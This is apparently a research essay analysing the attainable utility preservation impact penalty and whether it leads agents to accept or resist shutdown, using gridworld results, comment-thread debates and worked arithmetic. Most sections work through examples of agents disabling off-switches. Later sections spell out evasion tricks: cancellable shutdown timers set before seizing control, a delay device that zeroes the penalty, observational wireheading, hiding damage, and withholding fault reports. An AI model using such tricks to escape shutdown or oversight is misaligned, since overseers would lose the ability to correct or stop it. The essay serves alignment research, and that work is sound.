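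The cost of 0.67 in the table's last row also raises a question, because the goal is worth 1. If that were the only cost, full AUP would disable the switch and come out ahead. It doesn't, and the likely reason is that reaching the goal ends the episode. The auxiliary rewards then stop, just as they do at shutdown, so the agent pays λ a second time. With both costs, disabling the switch and reaching the goal comes to

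1 − 0.67 − 0.67 = −0.34,

while doing nothing is worth 0. This sum is worked out from the paper's formulas, ignoring discounting and the small penalties for moving about, and it assumes that the planners computed SCALE from a single no-op, as the paper defines it.

By this arithmetic, full AUP passes Correction only if λ is above 0.5, and it finishes its tasks in the other levels only if λ is below 1. The default of 0.67 is within that range. The paper doesn't report how full AUP behaves at other values, because its parameter sweep covers only the model-free agent.

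The paper also reports that five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good behavior, but this finding has the same limitation. It comes from tests of the model-free agent, which disables its switch at the default λ, so it is evidence about side effects on objects such as crates and vases rather than about shutdown. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later needed only one random reward in much larger worlds, but their aim was also to avoid side effects.

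### Does the choice of baseline matter?

Inaction AUP also passes Correction, even though it compares the agent's situation with one in which the agent never acted. At the first step, never having acted is the same as doing nothing from now on, and both end in shutdown. The agent therefore has no reason in Correction to behave differently under the two baselines.

Turner and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline because of the Offset gridworld. The vase would have fallen off the end of the conveyor belt if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for the intact vase on every step after the rescue. The agent collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt to stop the penalties. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, so the agent has no reason to undo it.

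The two baselines should also differ when people decide to shut the agent down because of something it has done. Suppose a robot spills paint and somebody walks over to switch it off. If the robot had never acted, nobody would have come, so under the inaction baseline it would still be on. Disabling the switch therefore keeps it closer to that baseline than being shut down would. The stepwise baseline starts from the present, with the person already on the way, so it treats the coming shutdown as the default.

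Turner told AXRP that this kind of reaction was a big part of his thinking when he chose the stepwise baseline. The Correction gridworld doesn't test it, because the shutdown there is scheduled from the first step and isn't a response to anything the agent does. This gap matters because people mostly switch a machine off after seeing it do something wrong.

Starting-state AUP is harder to interpret. The agent starts on, with time to disable the switch, so its auxiliary Q-values already reflect staying on. Disabling the switch barely changes them, but being shut down reduces them to zero. Shutdown is therefore the larger change from the starting state, which gives the agent an added reason to prevent it.

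Turner and colleagues attribute this agent's failure to the delayed-effects problem, and report that it leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1. The failure fits their definitions, but the exception is puzzling because a stronger penalty for departing from the starting state should make shutdown even less attractive. They do not separately explain the exception.

### Accepting shutdown when λ is above 1

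Model-free AUP also leaves the switch alone when λ is above 1, because the reward for reaching the goal is then negative. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary Q-value to zero, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent receives 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 this is 0.33, which is enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile. At λ = 1.2 it is −0.2, so the agent has no incentive to reach the goal and therefore none to stay on.

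This counts as accepting shutdown if the term means only that the switch works and the agent lets people use it, which is all a person standing next to the robot would care about at that moment. The result also satisfies the by-product claim as worded, because the primary reward alone would favor disabling the switch and the penalty changes the agent's choice.

But the agent leaves the switch alone because this kind of penalty makes the task not worth doing, and it would leave the goal alone in an empty room for the same reason. The penalty for disabling the switch itself is still about zero. Turner and colleagues note that above λ = 1, the agent never ends an episode by reaching the goal in any level.

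This gives little protection, as a small change to the task shows. If the goal is worth 2 instead of 1 and λ stays at 1.2, the model-free agent expects 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 for reaching it and goes back to disabling the switch at the first step. An agent with rollouts would get a further penalty of 1.2 for disabling the switch, for a total of −0.4, so it would still do nothing. A high enough reward would make it disable the switch too, but at least its penalty applies to disabling the switch, which is the right action to penalize.

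The result for λ above 1 depends on a convention of these gridworlds, in which finishing the job and being switched off both end the episode. A task that doesn't end the episode would be worse for the model-free agent. If it earned a little reward for every step it spent sweeping the floor, it would have a reason to stay on and no final penalty to discourage it. Raising λ wouldn't help, because the penalty for disabling the switch early would still be zero.

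### Would relative reachability pass if it counted gains?

In 2018, Turner predicted that relative reachability would pass his first six levels and fail Survival Incentive. It did fail Survival Incentive in the 2019 ablation. Turner and colleagues then suggested that the method's setup was at fault, not its use of reachable states. They expected relative reachability to pass all five of their levels if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Krakovna had made a similar point about penalizing gains in a discussion of the 2018 post, and said she hadn't yet tested it.

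Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a revised version of their paper, using the Survival Incentive level. They trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes, gradually shifting them from random to greedy behavior, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Besides relative reachability and attainable utility, they tried a simpler measure called unreachability, which measures only how hard it would be to get from the present state to the baseline state.

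| Measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreachability | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, gains and losses | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
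| Attainable utility, gains and losses | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |

The results in the inaction column support the prediction about gains. The agent leaves the switch alone when relative reachability is modified to count gains, but disables it when attainable utility is modified to ignore them. Penalizing gains is therefore what protects the switch here, under either measure.

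These agents did not need rollouts because the inaction baseline advances with each step of the episode. By the third step, the agent in the baseline, which never acted, is off. An agent that disabled the switch is still on, so it receives a penalty for the difference on every step until the episode ends. The penalty comes after the agent disables the switch, but a Q-learner can learn to expect it.

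The passes deserve some caution because of how Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight β. For each penalty in each level, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. In this level, an agent scores best by leaving the switch alone, so the search could select a β so large that the penalty outweighs the reward for reaching any goal. A pass means that at least one of the eight weights protects the switch, but the agent might not be able to do useful work at that weight.

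For the same reason, the failures are stronger evidence. Even a search over values of β found none at which a loss-only penalty protected the switch.

Unreachability passes the shutdown test even though it has no term for gains, which is awkward for the view that a penalty has to count them. Presumably, an agent that has disabled its switch can no longer reach the baseline, the shut-down state that inaction would have led to, and so receives the maximum penalty. Unreachability is still a poor general impact measure, because it gives the same maximum penalty to any irreversible action. It also failed under every baseline in Krakovna and colleagues' version of the crate level.

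The results in the starting-state column contradict the 2019 ablation, where the agent with starting-state AUP disabled the switch. Neither paper establishes why the results differ. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible, which takes the agent permanently away from the starting state. The difference may also come from the penalty strength, which Turner and colleagues held at 0.67 in the ablation while Krakovna and colleagues tuned theirs.

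There were still no results for the exact combination that Turner and colleagues had in mind, because Krakovna and colleagues could not test the stepwise baseline in this level. Their way of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment, and this level isn't deterministic. The version of relative reachability that they showed to spare the switch uses the inaction baseline, and in their vase level every penalty that combined this baseline with counting gains made the agent put the vase back on the belt. So there is good evidence that counting gains fixes relative reachability's behavior toward the switch, but not that any one version passes every test.

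Krakovna and colleagues also report that the benefit of counting gains disappears in the older gridworld by Leike and colleagues, which has a freezing tile and a button that disables it. They note that interruption in that level doesn't end the episode but leaves the agent stuck in place while it continues. The two levels differ in another way that matters for the by-product claim. In the older level, an agent that does nothing never steps on the tile, so it is never interrupted and stays free to move. Because this is the baseline, a penalty for departing from it gives the agent no reason to leave the button alone.

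## Does being shut down count as a penalized impact?

An agent that goes into a box or loses power can do far less than before. For this reason, a reader of TurnTrout's 2018 post expected AUP to penalize entering the box more heavily than seizing control. TurnTrout replied that AUP compares each action with doing nothing.

Suppose the agent could attain 0.9 of each auxiliary utility outside the box and 0.1 inside it. If it does nothing, people box it and it can attain 0.1. Letting them box it is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty is zero. Seizing control raises what it can attain from 0.1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.8.

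The reader then pointed out that the agent could do nothing for one step and seize control on the next. After a single idle step its prospects would still be about 0.9, so seizing control right away would hardly change them. The model-free agent in the Correction gridworld exploited the same loophole to disable its switch. The 2018 version guards against this by having the agent calculate two penalties for each action and use the larger. The immediate penalty compares attainable utilities right after the action. The long-term penalty compares them after the agent has waited out the rest of its plan. By then, an agent that did nothing is in the box.

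Turner also expected the immediate penalty to be substantial, since even one extra step of control is worth a lot compared with the impact of making a paperclip. This part of his reply is informal. Gains on some auxiliary utilities can't cancel losses on others, but each change could still be small.

### What doing nothing leads to

Turner's answer works for the box because people will put the agent there if it does nothing. In other situations, the penalty can favor staying on.

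| Situation | Going off | Staying on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People cut the power to a passive agent | No penalty | Penalty for a gain |
| The agent has to act before it can go off | Penalty for a loss | No penalty |
| Designers compare with the starting state | Penalty for a loss | No penalty |
| The agent fails unless it maintains itself | No penalty | Penalty for a gain |

A small physical difference can move an agent from one row to another. If people carry the robot into the box, it receives no penalty for going in. If they hold the lid open and wait for it to walk in, doing nothing would leave it outside, so walking in incurs the penalty of 0.8.

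Even when people shut an agent down by cutting its power, the penalty for preventing the shutdown is smaller if they will later restore it. Turner lists how an agent would reason about being switched off and then on again as an open problem, but the 2019 formula can illustrate the effect. With an auxiliary reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.67, the penalty for preventing a permanent shutdown is 6.03, so an agent with a single goal within reach disables the switch only if the goal is worth more than 6.7. If people will instead switch the agent off for eight steps and then turn it back on, doing nothing has an auxiliary value of 1 + 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 4.87, and the penalty for preventing the pause falls to about 0.70. The agent also gains less by disabling the switch, because it could still reach the goal after the pause, but it now does so if the goal is worth more than about 1.4.

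### When shutdown needs the agent's help

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. AUP is mostly relevant to whether the agent tries to prevent or cause the press. It can also discourage the agent from shutting down once the button is pressed, because it penalizes the agent for carrying out a shutdown order.

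Many ordinary shutdowns depend on the agent's help. An operator may wait for a robot to save its work, put down its load or confirm the order before cutting the power. If the robot never finishes saving, the operator keeps waiting. Saving its work then carries a penalty of about 0.6, the same as shutting itself down. The penalty isn't large, but the robot has no reason to accept it unless doing so earns it primary reward.

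Designers could add a reward for obeying a shutdown order. The agent would then have a reason to provoke the order, which is the balancing problem that Soares and colleagues described. Its obedience would also no longer be a by-product of the impact penalty.

A better remedy is to ensure that ignoring the order also ends in shutdown. Suppose people can cut the power from somewhere the agent can't reach, and will do so if it doesn't comply. The table shows the penalty for obeying immediately, calculated from the 2019 formula.

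| When people cut the power if the agent ignores the order | Cost of obeying now |
| --- | --- |
| At the end of this step | 0 |
| One step later | 0.32 |
| Four steps later | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.60 |

In either version of AUP, the penalty for obeying a shutdown request is smaller if the agent expects people to cut its power when it refuses, because obeying then changes less. A planner that simulates waiting until after the power cut would find no difference in attainable utility at the end of its rollout, since the agent is off either way. The 2018 version would still count the immediate loss.

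### Comparing with the starting state

A starting-state baseline gives the agent an added reason to prevent shutdown, since the agent starts out switched on. Even a robot that has finished its task and has no primary reward left to earn would do better to disable its switch. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner raised a related worry that relative reachability might strengthen the survival incentive, because an agent that is off can't reach any of the states it could reach at first. The gridworld results for the starting-state baseline conflict, so they don't settle how often it leads agents to prevent shutdown.

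Turner and colleagues argue that choosing a baseline means making an assumption about who has arranged the world well. Using the starting-state baseline means assuming that things are already as they should be, so even the movement of a clock's hands counts as a deviation. Using the stepwise baseline means assuming that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. Somebody walking over to switch off a misbehaving robot is one such response, and designers who use the starting-state baseline in effect tell the agent to treat that person as a disturbance.

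### An agent that has to keep itself running

The same reader asked Turner about an agent that will "die" unless it does things like getting food. If it did nothing, it would end up off, though nobody wants it off. Turner replied that he assumes the standby action keeps the agent running in a low-power state, and that an agent needing more than this would do nothing.

He cited Lemma 3, under which an agent does nothing if it will be off by the end of the epoch (its planning period) no matter what it does. A hungry agent could survive by eating, so it doesn't strictly meet this condition. But the rule behind the lemma, which sets the penalty at 1.01, applies whenever making a paperclip has no long-term impact. An agent that would starve while waiting would end up off whether or not it made a paperclip first, so it incurs this penalty even for eating.

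The rule also applies to an agent that people have promised to switch off on a fixed date. If the agent is certain that its power will go off on Friday, and Friday falls within the epoch, it does no work from Monday on. This is awkward for a machine that people switch off on a schedule, but Turner treats it as a safety feature and suggests that the agent signal when the rule takes effect, so that people can take it offline at once.

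Under the 2019 formula, a robot with a battery has a milder version of the problem. Suppose it looks nine steps ahead, as the planners in the experiments did, and its battery will run out in five. At the end of the rollout, it will still be on if it charges now and off if it waits. The penalty for charging is roughly 0.67, about the same as for disabling an off-switch under the same rollout, because the formula only compares an agent that is on with one that is off, regardless of whether a person or an empty battery turned it off. The robot may have to accept this penalty repeatedly, since a battery runs down again after charging, whereas a disabled switch stays disabled.

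The robot can avoid this by charging while it has more than nine steps of power left. Both simulated runs then end with the robot on and able to charge. This is harmless for a battery, but an agent could avoid the penalty for disabling an off-switch in the same way, by doing it early. A longer rollout would make the switch safer but leave the robot less time to charge without a penalty.

Designers can avoid the dilemma by defining the no-op (doing nothing) to include routine upkeep. They then have to decide which self-preserving actions count as upkeep, which requires some of the judgment that AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

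### Approval incentives

In most real situations, an agent that does nothing may or may not be shut down, and its actions affect how likely people are to switch it off. Suppose the agent can attain each auxiliary utility in full while it is on and not at all once it is off. An action that changes the probability of shutdown from q to q′ then has a penalty of |q′ − q|, which the 2018 version divides by N × impact unit.

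Turner calls the result "approval incentives". People are more likely to switch the agent off if they disapprove of an action, so the penalty discourages that action even though nobody told the agent what they disapprove of. He speculates that this would make the agent much less likely to do things people might object to and give it "a limited degree of value awareness".

The formula penalizes a fall in the probability of shutdown as much as a rise, so it doesn't quite produce the agent eager to please that the name suggests. If people are already fairly likely to switch the agent off, winning them over also counts as an impact. The benefit is that the penalty gives the agent no reason to charm its operators into keeping it on, but it also penalizes honest ways of earning their trust.

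Turner's remedy is for people to promise in advance not to switch the agent off until the epoch ends, the agent signals that its failsafe has taken effect, or they observe bad behavior. An agent that does nothing then has almost no chance of being shut down, so its actions can only raise that chance, and the penalty falls on behavior that people object to. The promise also stops people from using the switch for other reasons, such as cost or a vague worry that they can't yet tie to anything the agent has done.

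They would also have to tolerate idleness. One commenter on TurnTrout's post noted that an agent predicting what happens if it does nothing might simulate confused programmers wondering why it turned itself off. People often switch off a machine that appears to have stopped working. Suppose they would switch off an idle robot with probability 0.5 and a busy one with probability 0.1. Working then changes the robot's attainable utilities by 0.4. With the budget of 1 and the impact unit of 0.5 from the three-square example, the penalty for working is 0.8, and no task can be worth more than 1. The penalty would discourage the robot from working because its work is useful enough for people to keep it on.

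The paperclip scale makes the agent very sensitive to small changes in the probability of shutdown. If making a paperclip has an impact of 0.0001 and the budget N is 10, an action that changes this probability by a tenth of a percentage point uses up the whole budget. Turner expects most actions to change it at least slightly, if only through noise in the agent's model. The impact unit doesn't grow to compensate, because it leaves out long-term effects.

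Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based an objection on this. He argued that if people understand and accept the action that sets the impact unit, but anything else the agent does makes them slightly more likely to turn it off, then the agent can't do anything else. Turner replied that the more people approve of an action, the closer its average effect on the probability of shutdown will be to zero, so the penalty should allow approved actions. He added that he didn't yet know whether the penalty was too restrictive. In a later comment, he wrote that he had tentatively found a new form of the long-term penalty that removes the noise, though it wouldn't help with an action that really does make people more nervous.

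Shah also thought that relying on approval undercut one of AUP's attractions, that it isn't supposed to depend on what people value. Turner answered that nobody has to give the agent a model of human values. This is true of the penalty, but the agent's model of the world still has to predict what will make people use the off-switch. If that prediction is wrong, the approval incentive favors the wrong actions. The basic argument about the off-switch is safer in this respect, because the agent only needs to notice that people are about to use the switch.

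### Reasons to hide and to stay silent

Approval incentives depend on what people find out. Turner writes that an agent will go ahead with an action that has small, bad impacts only if it is "practically sure we won't find out", and he lists concealment among the known ways of gaming the penalty.

Suppose a delivery robot can save time by scraping along a wall, which adds 0.3 to its task utility. If people discover the damage, the probability that they switch the robot off rises by 0.5. In the units of the three-square example, certain discovery carries a penalty of 1, and discovery with probability r carries a penalty of r. If we ignore its other penalties, the robot scrapes the wall whenever r is below 0.3, so it would wait until nobody is around.

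Covering up afterwards is less attractive because each step has its own penalty. Scraping the wall in full view incurs a penalty of 1 even if the robot plans to paint over the marks. Painting over them then lowers the probability of shutdown again, which counts as a gain and is also penalized. But turning off the corridor lights first may barely affect the probability of shutdown, and scraping the wall in the dark then incurs little penalty. The penalty therefore discourages covering up afterwards but leaves the agent a reason to arrange secrecy in advance. Turner hoped to catch such preparations by also testing whether each step helps with the task.

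A similar problem arises when the agent has done nothing wrong but knows about a fault. This is an inference from the formula, not a claim in Turner's post. Suppose a robot notices that its grip is failing and that people will keep it running unless it tells them. Doing nothing here means not reporting the fault. If a report would raise the probability of shutdown by 0.8, its scaled penalty is 1.6, which is above the limit, so the agent never makes the report. Under the 2019 formula the penalty can't exceed λ, but even a small penalty is enough to stop an agent from reporting the fault if it gets no reward for doing so.

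The same reasoning applies to a broken off-switch. If the switch will stay broken unless the agent repairs it, the repair makes shutdown more likely, so AUP penalizes it. Soares and colleagues, by contrast, want a corrigible agent to make the repair. An AUP agent might let people use a working switch but not tell them when they should use it or that it has broken.

Designers can reduce this problem by making reports automatic. If a separate system sends the robot's sensor readings to its operators, they learn about the fault when the robot does nothing, and blocking the message changes the probability of shutdown. This works only for faults that the separate system can detect, which excludes anything the agent alone has worked out, such as a flaw in its own plan.

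### Safe to switch off in the middle of a task

A surgical robot may let people cut its power halfway through an operation, and the patient may die. The robot accepted shutdown but wasn't safe to shut down. Turner treats being safe to shut down as a separate requirement, which he calls being shutdown-safe. An impact measure should penalize plans that would have a high impact if somebody disabled the agent partway through. For example, he says juggling bombs shouldn't count as low impact just because the juggler is good.

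*Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that AUP meets this requirement. If an agent plans to open a door, walk across a room and sit down, it evaluates the first step by comparing opening the door and then doing nothing with doing nothing at all. It evaluates the second by comparing stopping after it crosses the room with stopping after it opens the door. It therefore tests what happens if it stops after each step. Turner argues that standing by and being off have much the same effect on the outside world, so switching the agent off shouldn't cause more impact than its budget allows.

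Under this test, the surgical robot incurs a large penalty for the first cut, because the patient will bleed if the robot cuts them open and then does nothing. The robot won't start the operation, even though the plan as a whole may be harmless. Turner lists this as an open problem, since some low-impact plans begin with steps that would have a high impact on their own.

Turner's evidence is a gridworld in which the agent has to cross the path of a moving dog. The AUP agent delays crossing until near the end of its plan, when it no longer has to count the effect of waiting in the dog's path. Turner takes this as a sign of shutdown safety, but the agent may enter the path because too few steps remain in the comparison for the dog to reach it. Cutting the agent's power at that moment could still leave it in the dog's way.

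The argument has another weakness when the agent expects to be shut down. Suppose the agent could start a fire in its workshop that would halve its auxiliary reward from the next step on. If the agent stays on, the fire lowers its attainable utility from 10 to 5.5, and the 2019 formula gives a penalty of 0.30. If people are certain to switch it off at the end of this step, its attainable utility is 1 with or without the fire, so there is no penalty. The 2018 version prevents the fire when shutdown is certain, because of the rule that makes the agent do nothing.

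This weakness comes from AUP's assumption that auxiliary rewards stop when the agent is shut down. Designers could add some auxiliary rewards that continue after shutdown. The penalty would then count the fire, but it would also be weaker for disabling the switch.

Turner also leaves open what happens to operations the agent has already started, which don't necessarily stop when the agent does. A robot that has turned on a pump can shut down without resisting while the pump keeps running. The comparison with waiting should discourage the robot from starting a pump that would flood the building, provided its model predicts the flood. If the model is wrong, people may notice the water and switch off the robot, but they will still have to find the pump and turn it off separately.

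## Can the agent lower its measured impact and still avoid shutdown?

AUP subtracts a penalty from the agent's score, so the agent gains from anything that makes the penalty smaller. It can do this by affecting the world less, or by making the two Q-values in the penalty nearly equal while carrying on with a plan that its designers would consider drastic. Turner noted in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that impact measures "implicitly incentivize mitigating the penalty".

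The agent has no reason to delete the penalty, because the penalty is part of its objective and without it the agent would later choose plans that its present objective scores badly. Turner also proves that, as long as the impact unit stays constant, the agent evaluates a plan the same way halfway through as it did at the start. But a capable planner can keep its objective intact and still search for plans that score well because the formula doesn't capture their effects.

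According to Theorem 1 of the same post, if an action changes how well the agent could do on its primary goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes attainable utility for at least one other goal, so the formula can't miss the action completely. A commenter on TurnTrout's post found the proof unclear but pointed out that such a goal is easy to construct. For example, a goal could score 1 for every history that contains the action and 0 for every history with the no-op in its place. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the change. A goal constructed this way may have almost no weight in the average, so a useful action could still have a very small penalty.

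### Seizing control and setting a timer

The reader who asked about the box also suggested a way around the long-term penalty, which compares attainable utilities after the agent has waited until the end of the epoch. Suppose people will switch the agent off in 100 steps. The agent could seize control now and program itself to shut down at step 100. It would then be off at the end of the epoch, just as if it had done nothing, so the long-term penalty would be zero.

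This agent does go off on schedule. But for 100 steps nobody can stop it, whatever it does.

The immediate penalty might still deter the agent. The reader thought that this penalty could also be small, because an agent that waits for one step can seize control on the next. Turner replied that the Q-value for any other goal is calculated as if the agent pursues that goal, and an agent doing so would undo the timer. Its attainable utility after seizing control would then be high, so he expected a large immediate penalty.

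This example, based on the 2018 formula, tests that reply. The only auxiliary utility is the fraction of the next 1,000 steps during which the agent controls the building. If the agent waits one step and then takes over, it can attain a utility of 0.999.

| What the agent does now | What it could then attain | Immediate penalty | Long-term penalty | Larger of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
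| Seizes control without a timer | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Seizes control and sets a timer that it can't cancel | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0 | 0.899 |
| Seizes control and sets a timer that it could cancel | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

The reader specified an irreversible timer, which is worse for the agent here because the immediate penalty counts the 900 steps of control it gives up. A timer it could cancel avoids this. Turner is right that an agent pursuing another goal would cancel the timer, but that agent would also take over after a step of waiting, so the values it could attain after starting the timer and after waiting are nearly equal. The actual agent leaves the timer running because canceling it would raise its long-term attainable utility from 0 to 1 and incur the full penalty.

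Whether 0.001 is small depends on the scale. With the budget of 1 and the impact unit of 0.5 from the three-square example, the penalty for seizing control is 0.002. With a budget of 10 and a unit of 0.0001, the penalty is 1, which is as much as any task can be worth. Turner's expectation that even one extra step of control would incur a large penalty therefore holds only if the unit is very small.

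He also pointed to the rule that makes an agent do nothing when it is certain to be shut down. If the agent puts the chance of shutdown at 99 percent, the rule doesn't apply, and the agent can still match what would have happened by default. The long-term penalty compares expected values, and a timer that goes off with 99 percent probability makes those values equal.

### A device that makes waiting as good as acting

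Another commenter on TurnTrout's post found a way around the immediate penalty. Suppose seizing control takes the agent 100 steps and is the best way to begin pursuing any goal. Before it starts, the agent builds a device that watches it for those 100 steps and then delays it by one step, unless the agent has paused at least once along the way.

| Steps until the agent has control | Without the device | With the device |
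| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent never pauses | 100 | 101 |
| The agent pauses once | 101 | 101 |

Without the device, each step of the plan brings control one step closer than waiting would, and the agent is penalized for that difference 100 times. With the device, the agent gains control at the same moment whether it continues or pauses, so its attainable utility is the same for every goal and the immediate penalty is zero at each step. The agent works through the plan without pausing, waits one step and then takes over.

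The trick also never meets the condition of Theorem 1. With the device in place, no single step changes the agent's prospects for its primary goal compared with waiting, even though the plan as a whole changes a great deal. Turner acknowledged both points but replied that the long-term penalty would still apply to the plan.

The long-term penalty is harder to avoid this way because the agent compares stopping after each step with stopping just before it, so the result of one step is the baseline for the next. In a deterministic world, the penalties for a plan must therefore add up to at least the difference between completing the plan and never starting it. That difference is large if people would switch off an agent that stopped partway, while one that finished would stay on. The immediate penalties don't build on each other like this, because the agent measures each one against a fresh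 pause.

A timer makes the two ends of the chain the same, since the agent ends up off whether it completes the plan or never starts. An agent could therefore combine the tricks by setting a timer it can cancel, building the delay device, and then working through its 100 steps with almost no penalty of either kind. Taking the larger of the two penalties does not help when both are close to zero. Turner did consider a plan that hides some of its impact in the smaller penalty, and suggested halving the budget N to compensate. Halving is enough for that plan, because the larger of two penalties is always at least half their sum.

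The commenter proposed a different combination, in which a machine would undo the agent's effects whenever the agent began to wait out the epoch. Turner objected that the cleanup would use energy and so have its own impact, and that building such a powerful machine would have a large impact. He and the commenter then disagreed about how much impact building the delay device would have. Turner said that building it would set back every other goal by a step, which making a paperclip doesn't do. The commenter answered that a robot moving its arm one centimeter toward making a paperclip also uses up a step. Neither gave numbers, and the answer again depends on how small the impact unit is.

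### Other ways to reduce the measurement

*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several general types of evasion and adds that there are probably more. Besides concealment, Turner mentions clinginess, in which the agent restrains people so they can't react to what it does. The remaining types involve the timing of the agent's actions or what it observes.

In *ex ante* offsetting, the agent acts in advance to reduce a later penalty, for example by setting the timer before it seizes control. In *ex post* offsetting, the agent tries to cancel an impact it has already had. Turner proves that this is impossible under AUP (Lemma 2). Each action's penalty is a sum of absolute values, so it is never negative, and further actions can't reduce the total.

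The order of the steps therefore matters for the timer. If the agent seizes control first, its long-term attainable utility rises from 0 to 1, for a penalty of 1. Setting the timer then lowers it from 1 to 0, for another penalty of 1. If the agent sets the timer first, the agent is off at the end of the epoch in every comparison, so both long-term penalties are zero. By Lemma 2, the agent can't offset penalties afterwards, so it has a reason to set the timer first to keep its total penalty low.

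Impact shunting postpones an impact until after the epoch, or beyond the horizon over which the agent calculates attainable utility. For example, a robot might seal toxic waste in a container that will leak the day after the epoch ends. Shunting is more useful for hiding damage than for escaping shutdown, because the agent gains nothing in the current epoch from a switch that fails in the next one. The risk to the switch is greater when the horizon is short, as in the gridworld experiments, which used nine-step rollouts.

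Turner suggests making the epoch very long, for example 100 years. The long-term penalty still captures less and less as the end approaches, which he lists as a flaw. People might remedy this by promising to switch off any agent that does nothing for a long time and then resumes acting. The agent would have to expect them to keep the promise, and Turner leaves open how far to trust this.

Observational wireheading works because the 2018 utility functions score what the agent does and observes, rather than the state of the world. The agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and controls what it sees. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off, so its attainable utilities are all zero by default. The agent disables the switch, but whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal, the device shows it a blank screen. A utility function that gives 1 for seeing the leftmost square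 now gives 0, just as if the agent were off, so the penalty formula gives no penalty for this goal. When the agent pursues its primary goal, the device does not interfere. The agent would still be penalized through goals that score its own actions, but the device removes most of the penalty if the auxiliary goals mainly score observations.

### Intent verification

Turner's main answer to all these tricks is a separate test he calls intent verification. He reasons that an agent working toward a goal should only do things that bring the goal closer. The timer, the delay device and the blank screen do not advance the primary goal, so an agent without an impact penalty would not use them.

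The test measures how well the agent could do on its primary goal by the end of the epoch if it took an action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. An action that does not score strictly higher than doing nothing incurs a penalty of 1.01, so the agent never chooses it.

Disabling an off-switch passes intent verification, because staying on helps with the primary goal. The ordinary penalty therefore still has to protect the switch, and intent verification is supposed to stop the agent from weakening that penalty first. Setting a shutdown timer as a separate step fails the test, because shutting off does not help with the agent's goal. But if seizing control and setting the timer count as a single action, that action may well help with the goal and so pass. Turner recognizes that this form of the test requires small, simple actions.

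The delay device is a harder case. Turner at first noted that the test would also reject all 100 steps of the plan, since with the device in place none of them is better than waiting. He then found that if the device delays the agent only 99 percent of the time, each step is slightly better than waiting and passes. By his formula, the immediate penalties then add up to 100 × 0.01 + 0.99, or about the penalty for two ordinary steps toward control, instead of 100. That total includes building the device, which the test still rejects. So the test prevents this plan only if the agent can't find a way to build the device that also helps a little with its task.

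The test may also reject ordinary work, even if it keeps the off-switch safe. Suppose a robot needs five actions to make a paperclip by hand, starting with picking up the wire, but could make far more by taking over the factory. The commenter who proposed the delay device pointed out that, after the first action, the best way to make paperclips is still to drop the wire and take over. Picking up the wire therefore achieves nothing compared with waiting, and the test rejects it. Only an action that finishes a paperclip is likely to pass, so the robot never gets that far and makes no paperclips. Steps toward taking over the factory do pass, although the ordinary penalty should then stop them.

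A milder version of the problem arises even without a factory to take over. Suppose a task takes five steps, the epoch has 100, and the agent knows exactly how its world works. At step 1, the agent can complete the task whether it starts now or waits, so starting is not *strictly* better and intent verification rejects it. The agent can't start until step 96, its last chance to finish in time. By then the long-term penalty covers only the next few steps, so intent verification delays the agent until that penalty is weakest.

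Where actions are too coarse for the basic test, Turner suggests allowing only actions that are part of the best or nearly best plan for the primary goal, and stopping when the plan's impact becomes too high. One critic objected that a low-impact agent has to depart from the best plan all the time. For example, it should give a machine only enough energy to make one paperclip, even if more energy would make success slightly more likely. This restraint is as suboptimal for the primary goal as building a device to evade the penalty, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

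Turner did not dispute that the test rejects some good actions. In the post he said this was better than being too lax, and in the discussion he argued that the hard part was blocking bad actions, after which designers could relax the test. He suggested that an agent might repeat the harmless first steps of its best plan. The commenter replied that if the best plan starts with seizing control, it has no harmless first steps. Turner described his suggestions as speculation and offered no proof that a relaxed test would block the tricks while allowing useful work.

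### Does answering each case settle the matter?

In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Rohin Shah objected to a pattern in these exchanges. He would raise a case that seemed wrong, then hear that some other part of the proposal dealt with it. He saw no reason to think that this other part captured the underlying concept. If it didn't, he wouldn't be surprised if a harmful case existed, even if nobody in the discussion could name one.

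Shah said Turner could change his mind by showing either that the proposal does everything the underlying concept would do, or that the concept doesn't matter because the proposal meets the needs behind it another way. Either argument would have to cover all possible cases.

Turner wrote that he was relying on intent verification because it seemed the most likely route to a formal proof that AUP avoids the usual failures of impact measures. The delay device supports Shah's worry, since it was not on Turner's list and it led to a variant that passes the test at every step after the device exists. In 2020, however, Turner wrote that people had repeatedly announced that some problem doomed AUP, and that the problem had usually turned out to be a fixable design choice. That record is a reason to keep working on the method, but it is weaker evidence that a finished version would be safe, because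 a highly capable planner may find harder problems than people have found so far.

By then, Turner was pursuing a different remedy. In a review of his own 2018 post, he restated the idea as an agent that maximizes a utility function while penalizing itself for becoming more able to maximize that same function, a special case he had mentioned in 2018. This version removes the opportunity for observational wireheading without a separate test of intent, because the agent no longer has an auxiliary goal to restrain while it pursues its primary goal freely. A device that kept the agent's measured ability low would also keep it from achieving its goal.

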